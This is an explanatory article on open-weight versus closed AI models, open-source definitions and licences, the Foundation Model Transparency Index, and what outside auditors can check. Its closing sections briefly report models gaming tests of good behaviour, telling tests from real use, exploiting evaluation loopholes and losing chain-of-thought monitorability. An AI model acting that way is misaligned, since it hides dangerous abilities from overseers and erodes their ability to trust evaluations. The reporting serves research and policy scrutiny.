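# Closed and open AI models: transparency, open weights and the case for global norms

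## What open and closed mean for an AI model

AI companies release their models in two main ways. The developer of a closed model keeps it on computers the developer controls and lets other people use it through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make the model work, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change it. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. Meta, Amazon, the French company Mistral and a group of Chinese companies that includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish weights, although some of them keep other models closed. Most of the confusion comes from the term "open source", which companies apply to almost any model that people can download, while the organisations that maintain the term's definition in software want it to mean much more.

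### Training and serving a model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Engineers write its design, called the architecture, as ordinary program code. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by and adds at each step. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs text through the network in batches. After each batch, a program compares the predictions with the real text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training on trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text. The developer then trains the same weights further on example conversations, human ratings and tasks with answers that a program can check. This teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

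The result is a file, often a very large one. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that fits on two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the analyst firm RedMonk thinks people are very unlikely to run it on their own machines (*How to Think About Open Weight Models*).

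Serving a model means keeping its weights loaded on computers that answer requests. Requests to a closed model go to the developer's computers through an app or an API (an interface through which programs send requests). The developer can add hidden instructions, filter the question or the answer, keep a log, or suspend the account. These measures are not part of the weights, so whoever holds a copy of an open-weight model decides which of them to keep. Customers can also use an open-weight model without holding a copy, much as they would use a closed one, but with a choice of hosts. Meta named seven hosting companies that offered Muse Spark Open through their own APIs on the day of release.

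### The parts of a release

Training produces more than weights, and a developer can publish or withhold each part separately. *AI openness*, a paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, sorts the parts into code, documentation and data, with the weights under data. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024), a Linux Foundation scheme, lists seventeen parts. A shorter list is enough to show what each part gives an outsider.

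| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Run the model privately, train it further, study its inner workings, remove trained behaviour |
| Architecture and inference code | The program that loads the weights and computes answers | Make the weights work at all |
| Training code | The programs and settings for training | See how the developer trained the model and repeat the method on other data |
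| Training data | The text, images and other material the model learned from | Look for a particular source, a bias or a copyrighted work; with the code, train a similar model |
| Evaluation results | Test scores, sometimes with the tests themselves | Compare models; with the tests, rerun them and check the scores |
| Documentation | Technical report, model card (uses and limits), data card (summary of the data) | Read the developer's account, mostly without the means to confirm it |
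| Licence | The legal terms on each part | Know what uses, changes and sales are lawful |

The parts of a model are more useful in combination. Slides on the Linux Foundation framework from FOSDEM, a conference of open-source developers, describe what each addition allows. Weights with basic documentation let people build products and fine-tune the model (train it further). Adding the training and evaluation code lets them validate the developer's benchmark claims, and adding the datasets lets them audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that a company with only the weights cannot identify the model's sources or assess its own exposure to copyright claims. Even with every part, few outsiders could afford the computing to retrain a large model, but they could still search the data, which is much cheaper.

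### The dispute over "open source"

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer publishes. Open-source AI requires more. The developer must release the weights together with the code and the information about data that people need to study, change and share the model, under a licence that lets them do so.

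For software, the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the Open Source Definition since 1998, requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. The preferred form was unclear for AI models, because people don't write a model's weights and can't usefully edit them by hand. It was therefore also unclear how much information about data was enough. The initiative consulted more than 100 people from 27 countries, according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), and its board approved version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

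Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone may use an open source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, and may study, modify and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer does not have to release the training data itself, but must describe all of it, including any that cannot be shared, and explain how it was obtained, selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list where others can find the public data and where they can get data from third parties, including data offered for a fee.

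*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, defends this mainly on legal grounds. A hospital may be allowed to train on patient records but forbidden to publish them. Laws that permit training on copyrighted text often restrict sharing it, and a work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. If open-source developers could train only on data they were free to republish, their models would be confined to a small niche while closed developers trained on everything else. The initiative also reports that volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the code for training and data processing more important for changing a model than the data. This fits ordinary practice, since engineers who adapt a model usually start from the finished weights and train them a little more.

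Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, argues in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024) that the initiative conceded the most important point, because the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind a system without its training set. Kühn also argues that the initiative gave more weight to companies that would profit from the label when it fitted the definition to existing systems. Kühn wanted the initiative to issue recommendations and wait, but does not know whether respect for users requires training sets to be wholly public and freely licensed. A developer more bluntly wrote "No data, no trust" on a mailing list (2024) for Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain under strict rules about what it may contain.

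The disagreement is partly about different freedoms. The initiative has a reasonable case on the freedom to modify a model, but the critics have one on the freedom to study it, because even a long description of the training data does not let anyone search the data for a particular book, a planted document or the answers to a benchmark test. The initiative's own position is also somewhat ambiguous. Its definition asks for a listing of public data, while the accompanying answers to questions require developers to supply "all legally shareable data". The stricter reading would answer much of the critics' objection. The initiative has since set up a fellowship that will consider revisions. *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week* names Google and Amazon Web Services among the launch sponsors, and both have an obvious interest in which models count as open source. The label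 also has legal value because the European Union's AI Act contains exemptions for open-source AI. This is one reason the initiative insists on a pass-or-fail test, while the OECD prefers to speak of a spectrum.

White and colleagues instead separate two properties that are both called "open": completeness, which is how many of a model's parts the developer releases, and openness, which is whether each part carries a licence without restrictions on use. Their framework has three classes. "Open Model" requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training, running and testing the model, along with the test data. "Open Science" adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and copies of the weights saved during training. The datasets may come under any licence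 or none, to allow for the legal difficulties that worried the initiative.

A restrictive licence on any required part disqualifies the release from every class that needs that part. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists BLOOM, a large model that a community research project trained in 2022, among the fully open models because its weights, data and code are all public. White and colleagues call it "source-available" because its licence forbids certain uses. The Open Source Initiative's checklist for reviewers describes its requirements as a threshold across the framework's classes. Judging by the two lists of parts, that threshold falls somewhere between Open Tooling and Open Science.

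### Four releases against the definitions

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models in December 2026. People can use it only by sending requests to computers that hold its weights, and it meets none of the definitions of openness. Customers also depend on the developer to keep a model running. AI Central noted that when Anthropic retired two older Claude models from its API in mid-2026, applications that called them would break unless they switched to another model. A closed developer can still publish evaluation results and documentation, and these can be more complete than those for a downloadable model.

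Muse Spark Open is downloadable under a restrictive licence. In its announcement, Meta accurately calls the model "open-weight" and mentions "limited commercial terms". According to Lambert, who follows these licences closely and has helped build fully open models, companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue, products must carry the words "Built with Muse", and an acceptable-use policy limits what anyone may do with the model. The licence therefore doesn't grant the initiative's first freedom, use for any purpose without permission, and the model doesn't qualify for the framework's lowest class. These terms change little for a hobbyist but may determine whether a hosting company offers the model at all. Someone planning a crime will ignore them, and Lambert adds that courts have yet to test many such terms.

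DeepSeek releases its models under the MIT licence, and OpenAI releases gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Both licences let anyone use, alter and sell the models, but neither company releases the training data. The models do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which also requires the training code and information about the training data. Mistral's Mixtral, also released under Apache 2.0, was one of the models that failed when the initiative tested its definition. Under the Model Openness Framework, such a release can qualify as an Open Model if the developer adds the required reports and cards.

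Even a permissive licence may not suit model weights. Apache and MIT are software licences, and White and colleagues argue that weights are data and need a data licence. RedMonk adds that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, a licence that relies on copyright has no legal basis. The Linux Foundation wrote a licence called OpenMDW to cover weights, data and code together, and submitted it to the Open Source Initiative for approval in August 2026. The submission led to a long argument over the licence's terms.

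OLMo, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was one of five models or model families that passed the initiative's trial, with EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5 among the others. Ai2 publishes OLMo's weights, training data and code. The initiative says these results are not certifications, but OLMo suggests that a requirement to publish the data would still have left a few models in the category. NVIDIA's Nemotron models come close to meeting such a requirement. Lambert says NVIDIA releases a good amount of the data, though not all.

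### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time but cannot undo the release. Once the file is on a public site, people copy it to private disks and other sites, and the developer has no list of the copies and no technical way to reach them. Deleting the original only stops new downloads from that address. Changing the licence affects, at most, people who choose to follow it. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely, but on a machine with no connection to Google, that right is little more than a legal claim.

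*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional". The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which publishes open weights itself and so has little commercial reason to exaggerate the point. It adds that the developer can no longer see how people use the model or trace misuse to its source, and cannot repair the model for everyone. The host of a closed model can replace a flawed version for all its users, whereas the publisher of open weights can only post a corrected file and hope that people adopt it.

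The same permanence often attracts users. A hospital or government department that has downloaded a model can keep running it after the developer raises prices, changes policy or goes bankrupt.

A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are published. This asymmetry is a stronger argument for delaying release than for staying closed permanently. But people who would have used the weights must go without them during the delay, and the developer may not keep a promise to open the model later. RedMonk cites the example of Behemoth, the largest of Meta's Llama 4 models, whose weights Meta never released.

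### From GPT-2 to Muse Spark

Researchers shared models freely before anyone had a commercial reason not to. RedMonk traces the practice back to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in 2018. That changed in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, saying that the model might flood the internet with spam and produce offensive text. It released smaller versions in stages and published the largest after nine months. GPT-3, which followed in 2020, stayed closed, and companies began selling access to closed models.

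Meta became the main exception. In February 2023 it offered the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. That July it released Llama 2 generally, on terms that let most businesses use it, and Mistral released its first model in September. By the end of 2024, Chinese companies were starting to take the lead in open models. DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model that December and those of R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025. Later in January, NVIDIA briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value as investors reacted to what the little-known company had released for free. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

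In April 2026, by contrast, Meta released its new flagship, Muse Spark, without weights, and Fortune (2026) reported that few people would be able to use it outside Meta's own products. Existing copies of Llama stayed in circulation. RedMonk found that, with rare exceptions, the largest and best-performing open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese. In August Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay in favour of American open-source AI, and Fortune (2026) reported a plan to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta released them on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. Meta wants to keep a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

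That October, the American start-up Reflection also released Beam, its first model. Lambert (2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*) counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models better than the best Western one, excluding Beam and Muse Spark Open. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 at the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, a year after Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, had questioned the idea of open weights. RedMonk gives his view as "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

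### Who publishes what at the end of 2026

| Developer | Recent open weights | Terms and other parts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | For the earlier Kimi K3, hosting companies above $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement | Raschka; Lambert |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Security review for companies above $10 billion | Lambert |
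| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8-Max | Apache 2.0 for the small version, commercial restrictions on the large one | RedMonk |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek series | MIT licence | Lambert |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Custom licence; Muse Wonder closed | Meta; Kitson |
| Amazon (US) | Ergo, December 2026 | Strongest American open weights | Raschka |
| Mistral (France) | Large 4, October 2026 | One trillion weights, on the download site Hugging Face | Stanciuc |
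| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Apache 2.0; main GPT models closed | Lambert |
| Google (US) | Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0; Gemini closed | Lambert |
| NVIDIA (US) | Nemotron series | Much of the training data as well | Lambert |
| Ai2 (US) | Olmo 3, November 2025 | Weights, data and code | Lambert |
| Anthropic (US) | None | Claude closed | Lambert |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading open-weight model, about three months behind the best closed model by Raschka's measure. Several of the strongest releases now carry conditions that their predecessors did not. Z.ai put GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026 but added the security review to GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3. Google loosened its terms for Gemma, a family of smaller models. RedMonk suspects money explains some of the tightening, since a company that gives away an expensive model still has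 to pay for it.

Training data is still the part developers most often withhold. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and a longtime campaigner for open source, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026. None came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

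## What transparency is, and how much AI companies disclose

Transparency in AI can mean disclosure, access or understanding. Disclosure is information that a developer publishes about its models and practices, such as what data it trained them on and who uses them. A company with a closed model may call itself transparent because it publishes long reports on its safety tests. Access is the ability to use or examine the model itself. Supporters of open weights often call a downloadable model transparent because anyone can look inside it. Understanding is knowing why the model gave a particular output. An engineer may call a model transparent because people can explain its answers.

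A developer can provide one of these without the others. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, keeps the weights of its Palmyra X5 model closed but has disclosed how much computing the training took and that the model cost $7–8 million. Anyone can download the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 3, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave Alibaba zero points for what it disclosed about the model's risks.

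IBM offers both disclosure and access. It publishes the weights of Granite 3.3 and describes the training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. Someone with all of this can recompute every multiplication behind an answer, but can't tell from those billions of multiplications why the model produced one word rather than another.

People can also get some understanding of a closed model. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reader may see where an answer went wrong without having the weights or knowing anything about the training data. The text may not reflect the calculations that produced the answer, so developers have begun to test how useful it is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about these tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4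 Thinking was the first in a standard model release to measure how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. OpenAI later reported a notable decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic publishes similar measures but defines them differently, so the companies are hard to compare.

An AI model can be called a "black box" because its developer keeps information secret or because the model is hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues use the phrase in the first sense, for documentation that leaves out a model's size and architecture. The developer could fix that by publishing a page of text. The second problem remains even when a model's weights are public, as with Granite, whose weights are hard to interpret even for people at IBM. A law can make a company disclose what it already knows, such as its data sources, but only research can produce explanations that nobody has yet.

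People also confuse "open" with "transparent". Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) uses "open" for models and "transparent" for companies. Even *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of what different groups need to know about AI, calls Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index the "Foundation Model Openness Index".

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

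The Index measures how much the developers of foundation models (large general models that people adapt for many purposes) disclose. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce it and have scored developers since October 2023. The 2025 edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four concern the inputs to a model, such as the five largest sources of public data, the amount of computing used in the final training run and the pay of the workers who wrote training examples. Thirty concern the model itself, including its architecture, test results and known risks. The other 36 concern use, including how many people use the model and for what, which uses the developer forbids, and how the developer reports incidents. Releasing a model's weights earns only one point directly.

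The team asked 23 companies for a report on their flagship model as of May 2025, and seven agreed. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company replied that its staff were too busy. The team then wrote reports for six important companies that had not submitted one, by searching their websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent built on Claude searched the same material separately and found information that the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Each company could then contest its draft score or add information, which raised scores by about ten points on average.

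| Company | Model scored | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
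| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 |

The average was 40.69, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition.

These scores, from the December 2025 edition, were still the latest in early December 2026, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some writers cite this edition as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) because the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper that year. Most of the models in it now have successors.

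### What companies keep to themselves

Companies disclose least about training data, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), how people use their models, and the effect of that use on society. On average, companies earned 15 per cent of the available points for disclosing properties of the data, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects, and eight of the thirteen earned none. They averaged 25 per cent on usage, 26 per cent on compute and 29 per cent on impact. Ten companies disclosed nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector that scored the documentation of 39 models, also reports weak documentation of data and compute, although almost all of the models had a documented architecture.

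None of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests it reported. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may show memory more than ability. Twelve companies published test results for their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Only four published an evaluation of risks when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies favor capability results because good ones help sell a model, while risk results may help someone sue over it. The same pattern appeared in the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which gave eight developers credit for demonstrating what their models could do and only one, Cohere, for demonstrating their limitations.

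Compute is a test of AI companies' promises to be transparent because they already have the figure. Hannah Ritchie (2026) of Our World in Data points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies must calculate it for regulators, but no developer of a leading model has published it. The research group Epoch AI makes estimates, but they can be wrong by a factor of up to 30, and it has none for almost all the leading models of the past year. Ritchie wants the figure because it would help show why AI is improving. If progress comes mostly from more computing, the time it takes to build chip factories and power lines will limit it, whereas progress from better methods could go much faster. Ritchie contrasts this lack of disclosure with a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company wants to be "extremely transparent", and one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei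 that the public deserves to know what is going on.

Google gave the Index team the fullest defence of withholding the compute figure. It argued that competitors could combine the figure with a model's size, its architecture and a summary of its data to work out Google's methods, and that attackers might use the same details to find weaknesses. That is a reason not to publish all of these details together, but a weaker reason for a company that already keeps its architecture secret to withhold the compute figure. Google also has a commercial interest in withholding it, as does Anthropic, which used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, calling the information proprietary. Security sometimes justifies secrecy, but companies seem to apply this reason unevenly, since Google and Anthropic both disclosed enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the point for that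 indicator.

### Open weights and disclosure

The developers of the five open-weight models averaged 50 points, and those of the eight closed models averaged 35. Open developers also scored higher on inputs, model and use separately, with the largest lead on inputs. This seems like good evidence that openness and transparency go together.

The average is misleading, though, because the open developers fall into two very different groups. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models people were far more likely to have heard of, average 30, which is below the average for closed developers. IBM alone accounts for most of the gap between open and closed developers, and without it the open average falls to 39. The median score is lower for open developers (32) than for closed ones (37). Thirteen companies are too few for any of these comparisons to show that releasing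 weights makes a developer more or less willing to disclose.

The kind of customer a company has seems to predict its score better than its release policy does. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's legal and technical risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data before it buys. A person who wants help with an essay mostly has no such reason. IBM advertises its openness about data to its business customers. Amazon is a partial exception because it also sells to businesses but scored 39.

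Open and closed developers also tend to hide different things. The figures below give the share of available points that six of the best-known companies earned on selected topics.

| Topic | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Training compute | 44% | 11% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
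| Risks | 20% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 29% | 57% | 71% | 43% |

DeepSeek disclosed more about how it built its model, while Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more about their models' risks. Part of this difference comes from DeepSeek's release of its weights. People need a model's architecture to run its weights, so a company that releases them can hardly keep the architecture secret, and it can't monitor copies on other people's machines. But it can still test the model for dangerous abilities and publish the results.

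More recently, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compared open-weight models with models whose developers had also released substantial training code and information about data. Islam and Zaman applied 24 of the Index's indicators, all about the initial training stage, to 41 releases available by late August 2026. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 indicators on average, and the 14 fuller releases met 16.07. The highest open-weight score was 10, and the lowest score among the fuller releases was 14. Islam and Zaman point out that this gap is partly a result of how the groups are defined, since releasing data and code both puts a model in the higher group and earns it points. The low open-weight scores are still informative, as none of the 27 releases gave an adequate breakdown of its training data by subject, and only one properly identified its public datasets.

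Disclosure does not reliably improve with later versions either. In Islam and Zaman's 24 comparisons of successive releases, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek scored 6 for its first three entries, then 5, 4 and 3. Meta's report on the first Llama named the sources of its training text and the share from each, but its later reports gave only broader categories. Someone who relied on the first report to understand a later Llama could easily be wrong.

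### Problems with the Index

The fall from 58 to 41 is the Index's most quoted result, but it exaggerates the decline because the indicators changed in 2025. Fifty-five were new, 36 were altered, and only nine stayed the same. Many of the changes made points harder to earn. In 2024 a developer could score by vaguely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

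The list of companies changed too. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, scored between 14 and 32. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average published score fell six points, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, while the overall average fell 17. The six-point fall reflects changes in both the indicators and the models assessed, and Anthropic and Mistral had stopped writing their own reports. Mistral's score also fell partly because its flagship changed from an open model to a closed one.

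Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Seven of the nine companies scored lower in 2025, while IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16. These changes are better evidence of how disclosure changed than the overall average is.

The earlier rise, from 37 to 58, has a similar weakness. In 2023 the team counted only what it could find in public. For 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that each developer disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. The public did learn more, but a company that submits a report will score higher than one whose information researchers have to find themselves.

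This effect is still large. Companies that wrote their own 2025 reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Some of the difference probably reflects real openness, because self-reporting companies also scored higher (4.6 points against 3.5) on six indicators that a developer can satisfy only with something already public, such as released code. The method may therefore have lowered DeepSeek's and Alibaba's scores somewhat, but it cannot explain Meta's 31, since Meta wrote its own report.

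A more basic problem is that the Index counts statements without checking whether they are true. If IBM says that its 8-billion-weight Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, it gets the point without anyone on the team inspecting its accounts. Readers can usually verify only that a company made a statement, although Bommasani and colleagues describe public disclosures as verifiable. The high agreement between scorers shows that they applied the rules consistently, but not that the statements are accurate. Companies can also learn to tailor their disclosures to the scoring. The 2025 team gave them sample answers, and almost all of IBM's disclosures follow the samples' format.

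A company's transparency score, whether high or low, isn't evidence of how well it behaves. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores how well companies disclose changes to models after release, says that low scores in its own results aren't evidence of bad conduct. Bommasani and colleagues also warn of "transparency-washing", where a company talks about transparency to draw attention away from its power or its practices. Every indicator counts equally, so publishing an organisational chart raises a company's score as much as publishing a risk evaluation.

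The researchers also have connections to the industry. Stanford's AI institutes have partnerships with IBM and Google, and Percy Liang, one of the Index's leaders, co-founded Together AI, a company that hosts open models. The team lists these connections and says the Stanford partnerships did not affect the scores. The Index remains useful as a record of what companies were willing to state publicly in 2025. Its detailed findings, such as which company withheld the size of its training data, are more reliable than differences of a few points in total scores.

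### The case for publishing the data too

In 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies warned the American government in an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. James Landay, who directs the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), agreed with the letter's general aim but thought it did not go far enough. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he says that releasing a model's weights without disclosing its origins is "open distribution" and does not make the model open.

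Landay argues for transparency mainly on scientific grounds. Researchers who want to know how training data gives a model its cultural assumptions, or how fairly it represents different groups, need access to that data. With the data and code, they could, for example, train two small models on data that differs in only one source and compare the results. Landay adds that major advances such as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, came from published research that others could examine and improve. He fears that if frontier work stays private, researchers elsewhere can build only on what a few companies choose to disclose.

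Work on public datasets supports the first part of this. Islam and Zaman describe an audit of C4, a large collection of web text, which found test questions in the data and filters that had disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. Someone who had only the weights of a model trained on C4 might notice that it wrote poorly about these groups but would have found it very hard to trace the problem to the filters. Other researchers found that removing duplicate passages from training data made models repeat less of it word for word, an experiment that required control over the data.

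But Landay goes too far in saying that without a full release people can only observe a finished system from the outside and guess. That is true of API customers, but researchers with the weights can examine a model's internal calculations, change them and see how the answer changes. With the weights alone, they cannot connect those calculations to the text the model learned from. Releasing all the training data would not automatically explain why a model behaves as it does, but it would let researchers run many more experiments that might.

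The main reply to Landay is that publishing training data carries risks that publishing weights doesn't. The most immediate risk is legal. Authors and publishers are suing developers over training on their work, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A public dataset would show every rights holder exactly what a company had used. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, told the Index team in 2024 that German copyright law required it to delete training data after use, so it had nothing to share. Google adds that people who know where a developer collects its text could plant harmful material there. A carefully selected dataset is also one of a developer's main advantages over competitors, even when they all publish their weights.

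Some of these objections are stronger than others. As the Open Source Initiative argues, privacy and copyright law can stop even a willing developer from publishing its data. Fear of lawsuits is a weaker reason for keeping the data from the public, because people whose work a company used without permission may have a legitimate claim, and they can't pursue it if they don't know their work was used. Bommasani and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of training data partly to remove the advantage companies now gain by staying silent. The commercial objection matters for a company that has to recover the cost of a large model, but it doesn't show that scientists can do without the data.

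Stanford HAI's standard is the "Open Science" class of the Linux Foundation's framework, but it would accept "a thoroughly documented, auditable account" of the data in place of the full dataset. That is close to the Open Source Initiative's position, which critics such as Kühn consider too weak. IBM goes a little further by giving outside parties such as auditors direct access to the data. This protects trade secrets better than publication does and still lets independent parties search the data.

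Some organisations release everything, and most of them don't need to sell the model. Ai2's OLMo is one complete release. Mozilla describes another, from a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Landay wants universities to build leading systems this way. He argues that they can work on longer timescales than a product cycle and pursue questions that bring in no revenue, but he doesn't say who would pay. IBM spent $10 million on a model with 8 billion weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 350 times as many.

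## What outsiders can check with different kinds of access

Publishing weights or training data gives outsiders something to examine, but it doesn't by itself make a developer accountable. A developer is accountable when someone outside it can learn what it did, judge that against a standard, and impose a consequence if it falls short. Restaurants are accountable for hygiene because an inspector can enter the kitchen, compare it with a written code, and close the restaurant. Without the code, the inspector would have only an opinion to offer, and an inspector who couldn't close the restaurant would have to hope that the owner cared about its reputation.

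Open weights partly meet the first condition. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers can look for biases, compare a developer's claims with the model's actual behaviour, and attack the model with the same public tools that a criminal would use. They don't need anyone's permission to do this. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, lists its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models under "No company involvement", while it tested GPT and Claude models in partnership with their developers. But partnership can bring restrictions. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published (METR, 2026).

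But weights contain no record of how the developer trained the model, whether managers ignored a worrying test result, or what the model did on the company's own computers before release. Releasing them also doesn't set a standard for the developer to meet or a penalty for failing to meet it. Developers can lose customers over what researchers find, but this is a weak deterrent when the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

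Closed developers lack an agreed standard too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for anyone to refute. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models to game those tests.

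### Queries, internal states, weights and documents

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors can't do their job properly if they can only query a model and read its answers. They wanted auditors to also examine the model's inner workings and see information from outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Each kind of access lets an auditor test different claims.

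An auditor who can only query a model can refute a claim that it never does something, since one counterexample is enough. Confirming the claim is much harder, because even ten thousand refusals don't rule out a phrasing that would have worked, and the auditor has little to guide the next attempt. The auditor also can't easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter the developer put in front of it.

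Querying a model has become less informative since Casper and colleagues wrote. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international scientific review, report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Developers have given some evaluators more access than customers get. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. Even so, METR found that its main measurement, on a set of software tasks, depended heavily on how it chose to analyse the results.

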